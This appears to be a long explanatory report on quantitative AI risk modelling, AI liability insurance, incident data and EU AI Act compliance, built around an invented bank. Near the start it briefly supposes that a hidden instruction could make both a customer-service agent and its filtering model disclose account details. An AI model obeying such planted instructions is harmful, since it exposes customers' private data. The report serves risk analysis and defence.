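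That calculation assumes the filter misses both kinds of mistake equally often. If the filter uses the same language model as the agent, the hidden instruction might work on both. The filter would then miss the two mistakes caused by the instruction and 5 per cent of the others, giving 2.4 disclosures a month, almost five times the earlier estimate. Two safeguards that fail 10 and 20 per cent of the time both fail in 2 per cent of cases if their failures are independent. If the bank doesn't know how the failures are related, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent.

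*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, traces the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to a 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety. The report argues that these methods suit AI less well because they require engineers to know in advance how a system can fail, and AI systems can fail in unexpected ways that are hard to notice. Most current AI risk models also treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that is rarely justified, according to the report. Checking this assumption gets harder as a model grows, since five inputs have 10 possible pairwise correlations and ten inputs have 45.

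A Bayesian network can represent some of these connections. It is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The bank could make "hidden instruction present" a cause of both the agent's mistake and the filter's failure. It would then need to estimate how often the filter fails with and without such an instruction, so the more realistic model requires more data.

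### Expert estimates and simulation

Where data are missing, organisations ask experts for estimates, which is called expert elicitation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, see or discuss one another's answers, and then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely each of a range of AI risks was to cause different levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years.

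A range is more informative than a single number. Suppose an expert thinks that a faulty update would most likely cost the bank €1 million, but that the cost could be as low as €0.2 million or as high as €7.8 million. Under a common formula, the PERT distribution, the average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (0.2 + 4 + 7.8) / 6 = €2 million.

The average is twice the most likely cost because the range extends much further above it than below it. If the expert lowered the highest cost to €3.8 million, the average would fall to €1.33 million, even if the most likely cost stayed the same.

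Monte Carlo simulation combines many uncertain inputs. A program draws a random value for each one, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. If it simulated 10,000 years for the bank, about 8,860 would have no faulty update, 1,070 would have one and the rest would have more. In almost nine years out of ten, the bank would lose about €57,600, far less than its expected annual loss of €297,600. Its managers could easily conclude from a few good years that the estimate was too high.

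In the simulation, tail risk also depends on the length of the period the bank considers. The worst 5 per cent of years cost an average of about €2.3 million, compared with about €0.4 million for the worst 5 per cent of months. The bank therefore has to compare two systems over periods of the same length.

### A six-step method and its use on cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines these techniques to estimate how much AI adds to an existing risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The table covers one of these attacks, in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small company's network, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom of roughly $100,000.

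| Step | What the researchers did for the ransomware attack |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combined types of attacker, target and attack, then kept nine realistic and distinct combinations |
| 2. Break each scenario into parts | Separated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker each year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Used incident reports, police and industry data, and an expert's review |
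| 4. Choose indicators of AI ability | Selected two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks by difficulty |
| 5. Estimate what AI adds | Asked experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Ran a Monte Carlo simulation to calculate expected annual damage |

The fifth step took the most work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and a confidence level for each of the 50 estimates. They then discussed their answers and repeated the estimates. This process takes weeks or months for one scenario, so for the other eight the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

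With the best AI systems of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, in which AI helps to write convincing personal emails. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder the attackers. But the simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, and this lowered the average by cutting off the highest values, as in the €3.8 million example.

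The researchers compared estimates from human and simulated experts for the ransomware attack. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 97 per cent too low. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

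Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and AI systems have become much more capable since. Comparing scenarios and stages is more useful. If most attacks fail at one stage, defenders know where to spend money. Specialists who disagree about the total can also find the input that causes the disagreement.

The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and three false figures.

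The simulation varies the experts' estimates of each average but leaves out the chance variation in actual losses around those averages. If the bank were certain of all its inputs, this kind of simulation would return an expected loss of €24,800 a month every time and never show a month with a €2 million loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably underestimates risk when rare events can be extremely costly, and recommend modelling those events separately. They also leave out some connections between inputs, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it succeeds more often.

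The third step, estimating the risk without AI, is useful for ordinary business systems too. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) compares a company's expected annual loss with an AI system to the loss under the process it replaced. If mistakes by the bank's staff used to cost €10,000 a month, the agent saves the bank €5,200 a month when only everyday errors are counted. When the faulty update is included, the agent costs the bank €14,800 a month more than the staff's mistakes did. Huwyler also suggests keeping a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent of the AI operating budget for unexpected problems. That rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't account for how large the loss could be. If the bank spent €600,000 a year on its agent, the reserve would be at most €90,000, less than a twentieth of a €2 million loss.

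### Scoring grids and composite scores

Many risk management products use a simpler method. Users rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, and the software multiplies the two ratings. Suppose the bank uses this scale:

| Rating | Chance of happening in a month | Cost if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below €100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 2% | €100 to €1,000 |
| 3 | 2% to 20% | €1,000 to €10,000 |
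| 4 | 20% to 80% | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above €100,000 |

The agent's everyday errors are almost certain to happen and cost €4,800 a month, so they score 5 × 3 = 15. The faulty update has a 1 per cent chance and would cost €2 million, so it scores 2 × 5 = 10. The grid ranks the everyday errors higher, although the faulty update's expected loss is more than four times as large and its tail is far worse.

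The ranking reverses because the ratings are ordinal, so they show the order of the categories but not the distance between them. A severity of 5 is not five times as bad as a severity of 1. The choice of numbers is arbitrary, and numbering the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep them in the same order but give the everyday errors a score of 20 and the faulty update 32. The top category also has no upper limit, so a loss of €200 million would score the same as one of €200,000.

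A grid can still help an organisation sort a long list of risks if each category has a stated range and nobody multiplies the ratings. Murray and colleagues describe a version with ten risk levels, where the categories span orders of magnitude and each likelihood level has stated odds. The bank could use such a grid to decide which risks need a proper calculation.

Composite scores can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose one agent scores 96 for accuracy, 92 for fairness and 40 for security, and another scores 76 for all three. Both average 76, but the first may be leaking account details. Srivastava rejects composite scores for this reason and does not let good evidence in one area make up for missing evidence in another. However, managers then have to compare several results instead of one number, which takes longer when a company has hundreds of systems.

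### Updating the estimate during operation

A risk estimate becomes outdated as the system and its users change. Some inputs are easy to update. If the agent's failure rate rises from 2.4 to 3.6 per cent and nothing else changes, the expected loss from everyday errors rises from €4,800 to €7,200 a month.

For rare events, the bank can use Bayesian updating, which combines an earlier estimate with new evidence. Suppose it gives its 1 per cent estimate the same weight as having seen one serious faulty update in 100 months. After 24 more months without one, the estimate falls to 1/124, or 0.8 per cent. If one happens within the first six months instead, the estimate rises to 2/106, or 1.9 per cent, and the expected loss from faulty updates rises from €20,000 to about €37,700 a month. Two years without a serious faulty update lower the estimate only a little, because that would be likely even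 if the risk were 1 per cent a month.

Old evidence may no longer apply after the bank changes its system. Under R-BED, each test result has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. In Srivastava's refund example, a major change to the model invalidates the tests of over-limit refunds, while a very small change to the prompt affects none of the evidence. The rule for small prompt changes may be too lenient, because a single new line in a system prompt was one cause of the problems with Anthropic's programming assistant. Srivastava also acknowledges that R-BED has no method for handling many small changes that add up.

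*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026) is a theoretical proposal for software that would re-estimate risk continually. It would predict how the AI system should behave next, compare the prediction with what happened, and treat a persistent difference as evidence of a problem in the data, the hardware or the model. It would track slow changes in these three components separately from the normal variation between interactions.

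Each component would have a risk budget. For example, the bank might allow €30,000 a month in total, with €10,000 for data, €2,000 for hardware and €18,000 for the model. Under the basic rule, the software would change how the system used those components only if the combined estimates exceeded the total, so the model could exceed its own budget while the other two stayed well below theirs.

Banerjee and Raju prove results about keeping within the budget, the speed of detection and false alarms, but each holds only under stated assumptions. They also say that a system's behaviour may not reveal which component is at fault. A misquoted fee, for example, could come from old data or from the model. The basic version of CENTRY does not represent human oversight or outside tools separately, although users could add them. CENTRY also cannot measure the cost of a harm directly, so the bank would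 still have to supply a figure such as the €200.

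## Are the estimates good enough to act on?

The bank estimated that its agent fails in 2.4 per cent of conversations and that 1 per cent of those failures harm a customer. The chance that any one conversation causes harm is therefore 0.024 per cent. The chance that at least one of the month's 100,000 conversations causes harm is

1 − 0.99976¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ > 99.99%.

Both figures come from the same data, but a manager could use the first to call the agent safe and the second to call it dangerous.

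### Choosing the event

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that a probability is ambiguous until the event is defined. A 40 per cent chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40 per cent of such days, or that it will rain for about 40 per cent of the day. At the bank, the event could be harm in one conversation, to one customer in a year, or to anyone in a month. A customer who contacts the agent ten times a year has a 0.24 per cent chance of harm over the year.

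The expected loss is €4,800 a month however the bank groups its conversations, but the grouping matters when a rule sets a cut-off for probability. On the five-point scale in the previous section, everyday errors get the highest likelihood rating if the bank counts by month and the lowest if it counts by conversation.

A company can also lower its estimate by collecting less data. If it equates probability with observed frequency, a harm it has never recorded has a probability of zero, and therefore a risk of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such self-serving choices "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. Reporting an upper confidence limit would remove the incentive to collect less data, because the limit falls as a company checks more conversations without finding the harm.

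### Units of severity

Severity also needs a unit, and most analysts use money. The European Commission concluded in 2021 that it could not put a monetary value on the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on such effects in individual cases. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad.

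At that price, the bank's disclosures of account details, one every two months, would add only €200 a month to its expected loss. But the harm includes the customer's loss of control over her information and her fear of how someone will use it, and neither has a market price.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of assigning them monetary values. Whenever a court decides that one right outweighs another, it reveals part of a ranking, and more decisions would reveal more of it. But the bank can't multiply a rank by a probability, so it would need another way to combine the two.

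### Severity first or expected loss?

The AI Act's definition of risk doesn't specify how to combine probability with severity. The obvious method is to multiply them and act when the expected loss passes a threshold. A severity-first rule discards minor harms, then estimates probabilities only for the rest. A probability-first rule starts by discarding unlikely harms.

If the bank can study only some of its risks closely, it could choose those with an expected loss above €1,000 a month, those it rates as serious, or those with at least a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given month.

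| Harm | Chance of at least one in a month | Expected monthly loss | Severity rating | Kept by expected loss | Kept by severity first | Kept by probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors | Almost 100% | €4,800 | Minor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosed account details | 39% | €200 | Serious | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty update | 1% | €20,000 | Serious | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rule leaves out a different harm, so a company that chose its rule after seeing this table could exclude whichever risk it least wanted to examine.

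Gasiola and colleagues think a severity-first approach fits the AI Act best. The Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, with some exceptions. The ban doesn't depend on how likely harm is. For systems on the Act's high-risk list, a low probability of harm can matter, but only after lawmakers have judged that kind of use to be serious. Lawmakers also weigh the purpose of the use. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

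Some legal scholars object that rights limit what a company may do, so pricing them is contradictory. A bank that could pay for each breach of privacy out of its profits, for example, would be treating a right as a running cost. Gasiola and colleagues reply that regulators must either sort systems somehow or treat them all alike, and that courts already measure how serious an interference is when deciding whether it is proportionate. They also accept that an interference with the core of a right outweighs any purpose the system serves.

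This reply justifies ranking harms to rights, but not adding them to a financial loss. The bank should therefore report its disclosures separately from the €4,800. The Commission has not published a method for calculating risk, and Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own method invites risk hacking. A severity-first rule makes it harder to dismiss a grave harm for lack of data, although a company could still underrate how severe the harm is.

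### How accurate does an estimate need to be?

An estimate is good enough to act on if every plausible value supports the same decision. The bank followed up only 200 failures, so its expected loss from everyday errors could be anywhere from about €1,300 to €17,100 a month. A check that halves this loss and costs €500 a month is worth buying at either end of the range. One that costs €5,000 a month is worth buying only if the loss exceeds €10,000, so the bank needs better data before buying it.

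Insurance is a demanding test of whether risk estimates match real losses, because an insurer must set a single price and loses money if that price is too low.

In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve writes that insurers need a measurement that correlates with how often losses occur, a link from that measurement to the size of the losses, and a way to model both across all their customers. He has seen no public demonstration of all three together. Some products avoid part of the problem by insuring performance. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold policies that pay out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold. To offer such a policy, an insurer needs a good estimate of the failure rate, but not of the harm that failures cause.

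### Why loss records are thin

Many insurers are avoiding AI risk instead of pricing it. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS, US state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. The report cites a 2025 assessment that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine standard tests of insurability, because the maximum loss is too uncertain, the frequency of losses is unknown, and insurers can't see which models their customers use or how well they control them.

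Claims are still rare, and those that occur may be hard to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in "silent" coverage, meaning older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. A claim under one of these policies may be recorded as a cyber loss or a professional error. The actuary Li observes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that an agent's behaviour varies and its audit trail is thin, which can also make it hard to establish what the agent did.

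Records also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Last year's claims therefore come from weaker systems doing shorter tasks.

Limited records don't rule out insurance. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) points out that cyber insurance developed before insurers had long claims histories, with the help of scenarios and measures of exposure. But the early cyber market also shows the risk of relying on unchecked evidence. Insurers asked applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. According to Proeve, half of those who said yes had not set it up properly, and insurers began verifying the answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

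### When every customer uses the same model

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1 per cent chance a month of a faulty update that costs €2 million. If the updates are independent, about ten banks claim €20 million in total in an average month. More than 20 banks would claim in fewer than two months out of 1,000, so €40 million would almost always cover a month's claims.

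If all the banks rent the same model and a faulty update reaches them together, the average is still €20 million a month. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 months out of 100 and €2 billion in the other. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for this. If a shared failure has probability *q*, then as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

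*q*(1 − *q*) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)².

The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so in the example the standard deviation is about €199,000 per bank however many banks the insurer signs up. If failures were independent, it would be about €6,300 per bank with 1,000 banks.

This kind of concentration already exists. Three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments of the largest general-purpose models, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier, because nobody can insure such losses adequately. If the bank's faulty update came from its supplier, a policy with this exclusion would not cover the bank's largest risk.

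### Can current tests set a price?

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Its main complaint, according to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), is that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, whereas insurers want to know how often it fails, how it fails, and whether it will fail for many customers at once. Developers also train models with the benchmarks in mind, which can inflate the scores and make competing models more alike. If developers withhold their strongest models from independent testers, insurers have to charge more because they know less about the risk.

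This criticism applies less to the bank's own measurements, which come from random samples of real conversations. An insurer would still need to know how many failures cause harm and what would happen if the supplier's model failed everywhere.

Trout and colleagues propose to close the gap with eight kinds of shared infrastructure, including pooled incident records, catastrophe models, technical standards and common policy wording. Insurers would use realistic, repeated tests as a partial substitute for claims data when setting prices, and get usage records from model suppliers. Trout and colleagues believe these measures could make billions of dollars in coverage possible by 2030. They cite a precedent in medicine, where researchers used insurers' closed malpractice claims to develop safer anaesthesia, and premiums fell.

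The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, led the work on the proposals. GovAI, a research organisation, lists them on its website, and one of the many co-authors works there. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think AIUC's warnings may be overstated because the company profits if the market for AI insurance grows.

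AIUC also created AIUC-1, a safety standard for agents, which Fortune (2025) describes as central to its business. The company tests a system with thousands of simulated attacks, certifies it and then offers insurance. Proeve objects that an evaluator who also sells the insurance is not independent. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a better reason than ordinary auditors to judge risk honestly, because they pay when they are wrong. That argument may be weaker for AIUC, because Beazley, an established insurer, issues its policies and presumably bears much of the cost of a mistaken certificate.

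The best evidence for AIUC-1 would be fewer incidents at certified companies than at similar uncertified ones. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the AIUC-led proposals, acknowledges in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that no large long-term study has yet compared the two groups' incident rates.

### Pricing each action

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers shouldn't set one price per AI product, because the same agent can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a payments department. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, prices each episode (one task for one customer) together with its trace, the record of the agent's messages and tool calls.

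Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores how irreversible the action is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Fixed rules then combine the trace with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy:

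expected claim = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)].

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* measures how far the loss can be attributed to the agent, *ρ* is the share the customer bears, *S* is the loss, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose an episode has a 1 per cent chance of causing a €21,000 loss, with *v* at 0.8, a deductible of €1,000, a limit of €50,000 and a customer share of 10 per cent. The expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × €20,000, or €144. To set the premium, the insurer adds a margin and a charge for tail risk.

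A test of this used five simulated sets of 5,000 episodes, with four kinds of customer. Pricing by product alone gave an average error of about $17,700 per episode. Including the customer, task and trace reduced it to $569. Under the product-only price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. In a real market, the low-risk customers would probably leave, and the price would rise for everyone else.

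The size of this improvement is weak evidence about real claims, because the researchers generated the losses from rules they wrote. Those rules use the customer, task and trace, so a price based on the same information was bound to come close. The experiment shows how badly a single price would do if real losses followed similar rules, but it doesn't show that they do.

Other checks are only partly reassuring. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the amounts. The researchers also applied the method to 1,000 real traces from coding agents, but the rules still determined the losses. In a separate test on 5,000 coding traces, the risk score ranked a run that went wrong above one that didn't about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence about which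 pricing policies work better, not as insurance rates.

One result also shows that accurate average prices aren't enough. In the simulations, premiums without a charge for tail risk covered the insurer's claims and costs in only 4.5 per cent of cases. The heaviest charge tested raised that share to 79.8 per cent, but fewer customers bought insurance.

### Why incident databases give counts but not rates

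Public databases of AI incidents can show what kinds of harm occur and how severe they can be. Xu and colleagues used a database of 10,037 security incidents to check that their rules covered the main kinds of loss.

Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. If one bank reports 30 harmful conversations out of a million and another reports 10 out of 100,000, the second has fewer incidents but more than three times the rate. A database that records only the incident counts would make the first bank look worse.

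The same problem affects national trends. CSIS reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 137 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300 per cent in 2025. Lawsuits per dollar spent therefore fell by about 40 per cent. This comparison is crude, because spending is a poor measure of use and lawsuits are filed after a delay, but it suggests that lawsuits became less frequent relative to use even as their number rose.

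Reporting is uneven too. If journalists cover chatbots more closely this year than last, the number of recorded incidents rises even when the systems are no worse. CSIS proposes a US incident database modelled on aviation's reporting system and expects it to supply the missing data on both frequency and severity. It would help most with severity, because to estimate frequency the government would also need to know how much companies use their systems and what share of incidents they report.

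### A sector that records both exposure and harm

The evidence is better for driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs them in five US areas, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. US law requires it to report crashes, including minor ones, to the federal road safety regulator. The company compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, using police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. The comparison leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

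| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any airbag inflated | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The published figures imply three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in a count as small as three, the reduction would be between about 85 and 99 per cent.

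It also matters whether the comparison counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash, so it must compare them with crashed vehicles in the human records. In the US in 2022, the human rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but 1.9 crashes. Using the lower figure would have made Waymo look much worse.

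The injury figure for human drivers is adjusted upward because police never hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used peer-reviewed methods and published data that outsiders can check. The results apply to particular places and conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, in cities with little snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers, so it is a lower standard than a careful, sober driver. Waymo says the comparison measures its effect on road safety and doesn't determine how safe is safe enough.

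The bank has some of the same ingredients:

| What a comparison needs | Driverless taxis | The bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles without a human driver | Conversations in the log |
| A clear definition of harm | Injury or inflated airbag | The bank must write one |
| Complete reports of harm | The law requires them | Many customers never complain |
| A benchmark | Human drivers in the same areas | Staff who handle similar requests |

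The bank could make a fair comparison for a common harm, such as wrongly refusing a refund. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 refund requests to the agent and 1,000 to staff, and experts then review every decision. If the agent wrongly refuses 20 customers and staff wrongly refuse 40, the agent's rate is 2 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Comparing how often the agent and staff disclose account details would take far longer. If staff did so once every two months, the bank would need almost ten years to record 58 cases, the number expected of human drivers in the Waymo comparison.

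## What must organisations record and prove, and how does software do it?

A company may have to prove to a regulator what it measured about its AI systems and how it responded. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, such as models that judge whether people qualify for credit. Lawmakers postponed most of these duties in July 2026, but researchers and companies have already built software to help meet them.

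### The AI Act's duties

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that a company can be a provider even if it develops a system only for its own use. The invented bank built its own credit model, so it has both sets of duties. Its customer-service agent only answers questions and blocks cards, and neither task is on the high-risk list.

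The risk management rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page require providers to identify and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, using data from its operation. Providers must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the bank can't choose a pass mark after seeing its results. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't set a standard for that judgement.

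Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a system to log events automatically. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The Act doesn't specify which data to log (appliedAI Institute, *Record-keeping*). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

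If the bank kept the credit model's inputs and scores for only six months, it would delete them before it could compare them with the one-year outcome.

Deployers must keep logs for the same minimum period. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that they must monitor the system, tell people they are subject to its use, and assign human oversight to staff with the necessary competence and authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system is a risk even when staff follow the instructions must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

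Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. For the credit model, the plan might cover default rates, approval rates by group and missing data.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For the bank, the most likely serious incident is unlawful discrimination. Providers have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The first report can be incomplete.

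The provider must then investigate, but must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Retraining the credit model immediately after an alarm could destroy the evidence, so the bank should save a copy of the old version. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance in late September 2025, although the Act had required the final version by 2 August.

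### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, 2026) delayed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The National Law Review explains that the first group includes credit assessment and the second includes medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late.

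The Omnibus also changed the rules for monitoring plans. The original Article 72, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* prints beside the new one, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The amended text on EUR-Lex requires only guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, just three months before the duties begin for credit models. The Omnibus's preamble describes this template as voluntary. Providers must still have a plan, but they can write one that suits them. Regulators will find it harder to compare plans with different layouts.

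The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. The new monitoring rule supports her view, since providers must still write the same kind of plan.

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. The new dates cover only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 9, 12, 19 and 26. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general start date of 2 August 2026 still holds for provisions without a specific date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats Articles 72 and 73 as already applying to some Annex I products. But Section 1, which classifies systems as high-risk, and Section 2, which sets the requirements that providers must monitor under Article 72,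 do not apply yet, so providers could reasonably disagree about whether they have anything to report.

An exemption for older systems seems to cover the bank's current model. If a system is in use before the Act's start date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The bank could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving its model's design unchanged, which gives it a reason to postpone improvements.

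### No harmonised standard yet

A company can prove compliance more easily if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Regulators then presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI Act standard had been cited by April 2026. The first, prEN 18286 on quality management, was still out for public comment.

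Companies can already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it doesn't create this presumption. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues consider certification under it the best available sign of care, but say the standard covers how a company organises its work, not the technical evidence that Articles 9 to 15 require.

### Financial, medical and US federal rules

Some organisations already have similar duties under other laws, such as the EU financial services rules on how banks govern themselves. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank that complies with those rules has also met its duty as a deployer to monitor the system. The invented bank is also the provider of its own model, so it would still need a monitoring plan under Article 72, though it could add this to an existing plan that gives equivalent protection.

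The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, with deadlines much like those in the AI Act. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The US government's FedRAMP programme, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires suppliers to submit security evidence in a machine-readable format called OSCAL, according to Cilla Ugarte and colleagues. FedRAMP covers cybersecurity, so a supplier could pass without testing whether its AI treats people fairly.

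### One duty, seven steps

Governance software turns a legal duty into a series of records and checks. The following example uses the month of loans from the discussion of bias to show how software might handle the bank's duty under Article 72 to monitor its credit model.

| Step | What the software stores or does | The bank's credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Lists the system's purpose, version and owner | Decides 8,000 loan applications a month; the head of lending is responsible |
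| Applicable rule | Matches the purpose to legal duties | Credit assessment is high-risk, so the bank must monitor the model |
| Control | States a condition that a program can check | Each month's impact ratio must be at least 0.80 |
| Test | Calculates the result from the log | 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76 |
| Evidence record | Saves the result, threshold, date, data and model version | "Failed: 0.76, minimum 0.80" |
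| Alert | Opens a case for a named person | The head of lending has five days to respond |
| Human approval | Records the decision and the reasons | She approves a trial of loans to 200 refused applicants and keeps the model running |

The Act doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so the bank had to choose the 0.80 itself.

This process can't start for a system that nobody has registered. Suppose a marketing team uses a language model to decide which customers receive loan offers, and never tells the compliance department. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that searches operating records for unregistered AI systems and adds them to the inventory. It would find only systems that send records to a platform it scans. The paper also distinguishes checking a system's settings from testing its behaviour. Older compliance tools can check whether encryption is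 on, but no setting shows whether a credit model is biased, so that requires a test of the model's behaviour.

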